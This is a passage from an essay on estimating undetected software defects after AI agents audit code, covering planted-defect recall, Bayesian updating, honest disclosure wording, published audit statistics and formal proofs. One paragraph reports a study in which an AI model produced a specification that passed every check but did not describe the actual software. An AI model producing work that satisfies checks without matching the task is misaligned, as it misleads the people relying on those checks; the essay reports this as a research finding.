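The owner fixes the 16 defects, leaves the planted ones in the copy and runs the same two agents again. They report the same 15 planted defects and no real ones.

The measured recall does not apply to any original defects still in the code, because it was an average over all the defects, including the easy ones, and this pair has already missed any that remain. A clean report therefore can't rule out three or more of them at the usual 5% level, as it would if a recall of 75% still applied.

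Suppose the owner expects 5.33 remaining defects before the second run and considers two explanations equally likely. Either the pair misses defects by chance, with an independent 75% chance of finding each one on every run, or it always finds the same three quarters of the defects and never finds the rest. If misses are due to chance, the second run is expected to find four more defects. If the number remaining also follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the run finds none is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. If the pair never finds the remaining defects, a clean report is certain.

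After the clean report, the second explanation is 98% likely. The chance explanation would leave 1.33 defects on average, so the expected number is

$$0.982\times5.33+0.018\times1.33=5.26$$

The estimate has fallen from 5.33 to 5.26. An owner who started out 90% sure that misses were due to chance would still expect 4.8. The estimate falls further if the owner was less sure of the 5.33 to begin with. It falls to 4.5 with an exponential prior whose mean is 5.33, if the two explanations are again equally likely.

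The planted defects support the second explanation. The agents missed the same five both times. If they had an independent 75% chance of finding each one on the second run, they would miss all five again about one time in a thousand.

The second run is more useful as a check on the repairs, especially if an AI system wrote them. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, describes a 2026 benchmark, PatchBench, in which the best agent correctly fixed 59% of the vulnerabilities. Every agent failed to fix the same 67 of the 213. Rerunning the original exploit isn't enough, because a patch can block that exploit and leave other ways to trigger the same fault. The auditing agents have already found these 16 defects once, so they have a fair chance of noticing any that remain. But they may miss new defects introduced by the repairs, which would add to the 5.26.

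### What the owner could honestly publish

After the second run, the owner could publish this sentence, and it would be true:

> No vulnerabilities found.

A statement that a clinic could use to judge the risk would be longer:

> In October 2026, two AI auditors using models from different developers separately searched version 4.2 of the booking service. We counted only defects that an outsider or a patient could exploit on a test copy, and we counted defects that shared a fix as one. Neither auditor opened the module that imports paper records, so we make no claim about it. The auditors found 16 defects: six were on both lists, six only on the first and four only on the second. They also found 15 of the 20 defects we had planted. We estimate that they missed about five real defects, but if they share blind spots, they could have missed 40 or more. After we fixed the 16, the same auditors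 found nothing new. We have not lowered our estimate much, because they would probably miss the same defects again.

Publishing the three overlap counts lets readers redo the calculation with whatever odds ratio they find credible. The owner should also keep the names and settings of the models and harnesses, since recall depends on them.

Some owners will worry, with reason, that admitting to five missed defects puts them at a disadvantage against a competitor who reports only that its audit found nothing. Most of that disadvantage would disappear if customers asked both companies for their planted-defect results.

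### What published audits and guidance disclose

AI audit programmes publish a good deal about their findings, mostly about whether they are real. In its first update on Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, Anthropic reports 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source code, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic explains that the first percentage, the *true positive rate*, includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

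This percentage measures *precision*, the share of reported findings that are real. Precision does not determine recall. An auditor that reports one real vulnerability and misses 99 has 100% precision but only 1% recall.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. For a maintainer with little time, that filtering matters more than any recall figure, but a user who wants to know what bugs remain needs different information.

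Cloudflare comes closer to supplying it. It publishes how many findings survive each stage (12,057 of 20,799 candidates passed the first validation). It also reports that a single run finds only about half the bugs that several runs find together, and that repeated runs still turn up new bugs. That half is a share of what its own system can find, so a single run's recall for all the bugs in the code must be lower.

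OpenSSF advises developers to keep going until repeated runs, using several approaches, stop finding anything useful. This is a sensible stopping rule, and using several approaches makes it much better than rerunning one tool. But the announcement, also by Wheeler, doesn't mention estimating what is left at that point. Xint, which sells AI security testing, goes further, telling customers that if repeated scans detect nothing, security at that time "can be considered stable". The clinics' second run would meet that test whether five defects or 40 remained in the code.

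### Proving that a class of defect is absent

For some kinds of defect, an owner can avoid estimating recall by proving that the code contains none. A *formal proof* covers every input within its scope, and a computer checks each step. Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI agents now write many of them.

The security firm Trail of Bits used this approach in an audit of Miden, a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which can prove to others that a program ran correctly without their having to rerun it. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm spent six months before the review having agents build tools for Miden's unusual programming language. One was a model of the machine written in Lean, and work on it produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, covering what Dahlgren calls "a large component" of Miden's core library. The tools also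 found real security issues, including a missing input check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal account holders' funds.

Those 95 proofs are stronger evidence than any number of clean reports for the procedures and properties they cover. They don't cover the rest of the library, and because they are about the Lean model, they hold for the real machine only if the model matches it.

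A defect can also lie outside what someone chose to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs, made with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each proof shows that one of a library's existing fuzz tests does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that a fuzz test usually calls a library in one fixed order.

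Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in chunks. Its fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this test never crashes is correct. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount left, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end. They propose tests that cover every legal sequence of calls, though they accept that proofs about these tests are harder.

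The compression program lean-zip shows both the strength and the limits of proof. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved that decompressing its output returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another agent then fuzzed it 105 million times and found no memory faults in the program's own code. The fuzzing did reveal a way to crash the program through its archive reader, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assume is correct.

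If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, someone has to check that the specification describes the right program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that when researchers asked Claude to model a particular piece of software, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the software. In the benchmark this case comes from, models from leading developers scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the actual code.

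Checking specifications takes people's time even if the proofs don't. When the company Succinct formalised a cryptographic method with Claude, the main human bottleneck was preparing readable definitions and theorem statements (*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*). The proofs can be very long. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers 22 functions of a compression library, and the proof for one of them took 183,268 lines.

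A proof therefore needs as careful a statement of what it covers as an audit does. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved, what they trust, and what they have left unproved. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a well-known proof of correctness, already publish such a list in *What the Proofs Assume*, which includes the assumption that the proof checker works.

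For the clinics, a proof might be worthwhile for the few hundred lines of code that decide who may open a patient's record. The owner would first have to write down exactly who is allowed to, and doing so could expose mistakes before the proof is started.

### Another reviewer or a better estimate

If the owner has money left after the first run, they could plant 60 more defects. If the agents again find 75%, the interval for recall narrows to between 65% and 83%, and the range for missed defects shrinks from 2–14 to 3–9. But the agents would find no more real defects, and the owner still wouldn't know whether planted defects resemble real ones.

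The other option is to hire a human tester who also uses a fuzzer. Suppose the tester searches the unrepaired copy, finds nine of the 16 known defects and adds seven new ones. The owner can fix the seven new defects and gets a better estimate. If the two agents count as one reviewer and the tester as the other, the estimated total is 16 × 16 / 9, or about 28. The agents therefore missed about 12, the same number that an odds ratio of 3 would give, and about five remain after the tester's work. This calculation works only if the owner has kept the unrepaired copy.

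A different AI model could also find many more issues. In the Echo study that Mitchell describes, any two of the three models together found about 88 of the 121 issues on average, so the third added about 33. Some of those issues may not be real. Running the same system again is cheaper, since each further pass costs Cloudflare about half as much as the first hunt. But two further passes cost about as much as a first hunt by a different system, and in the clinics' audit the second pass found nothing.

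I would expect most owners to gain more from the different reviewer.

A better estimate is more useful when a decision depends on the number. If the owner would replace the booking service when more than ten defects remain, a range of 2–14 doesn't settle the decision, but a range of 3–9 would, provided the planted defects are realistic. The first 20 planted defects are also more useful than the next 60. If the agents had found only three of those 20, the owner would have known to replace the agents before paying for another run.
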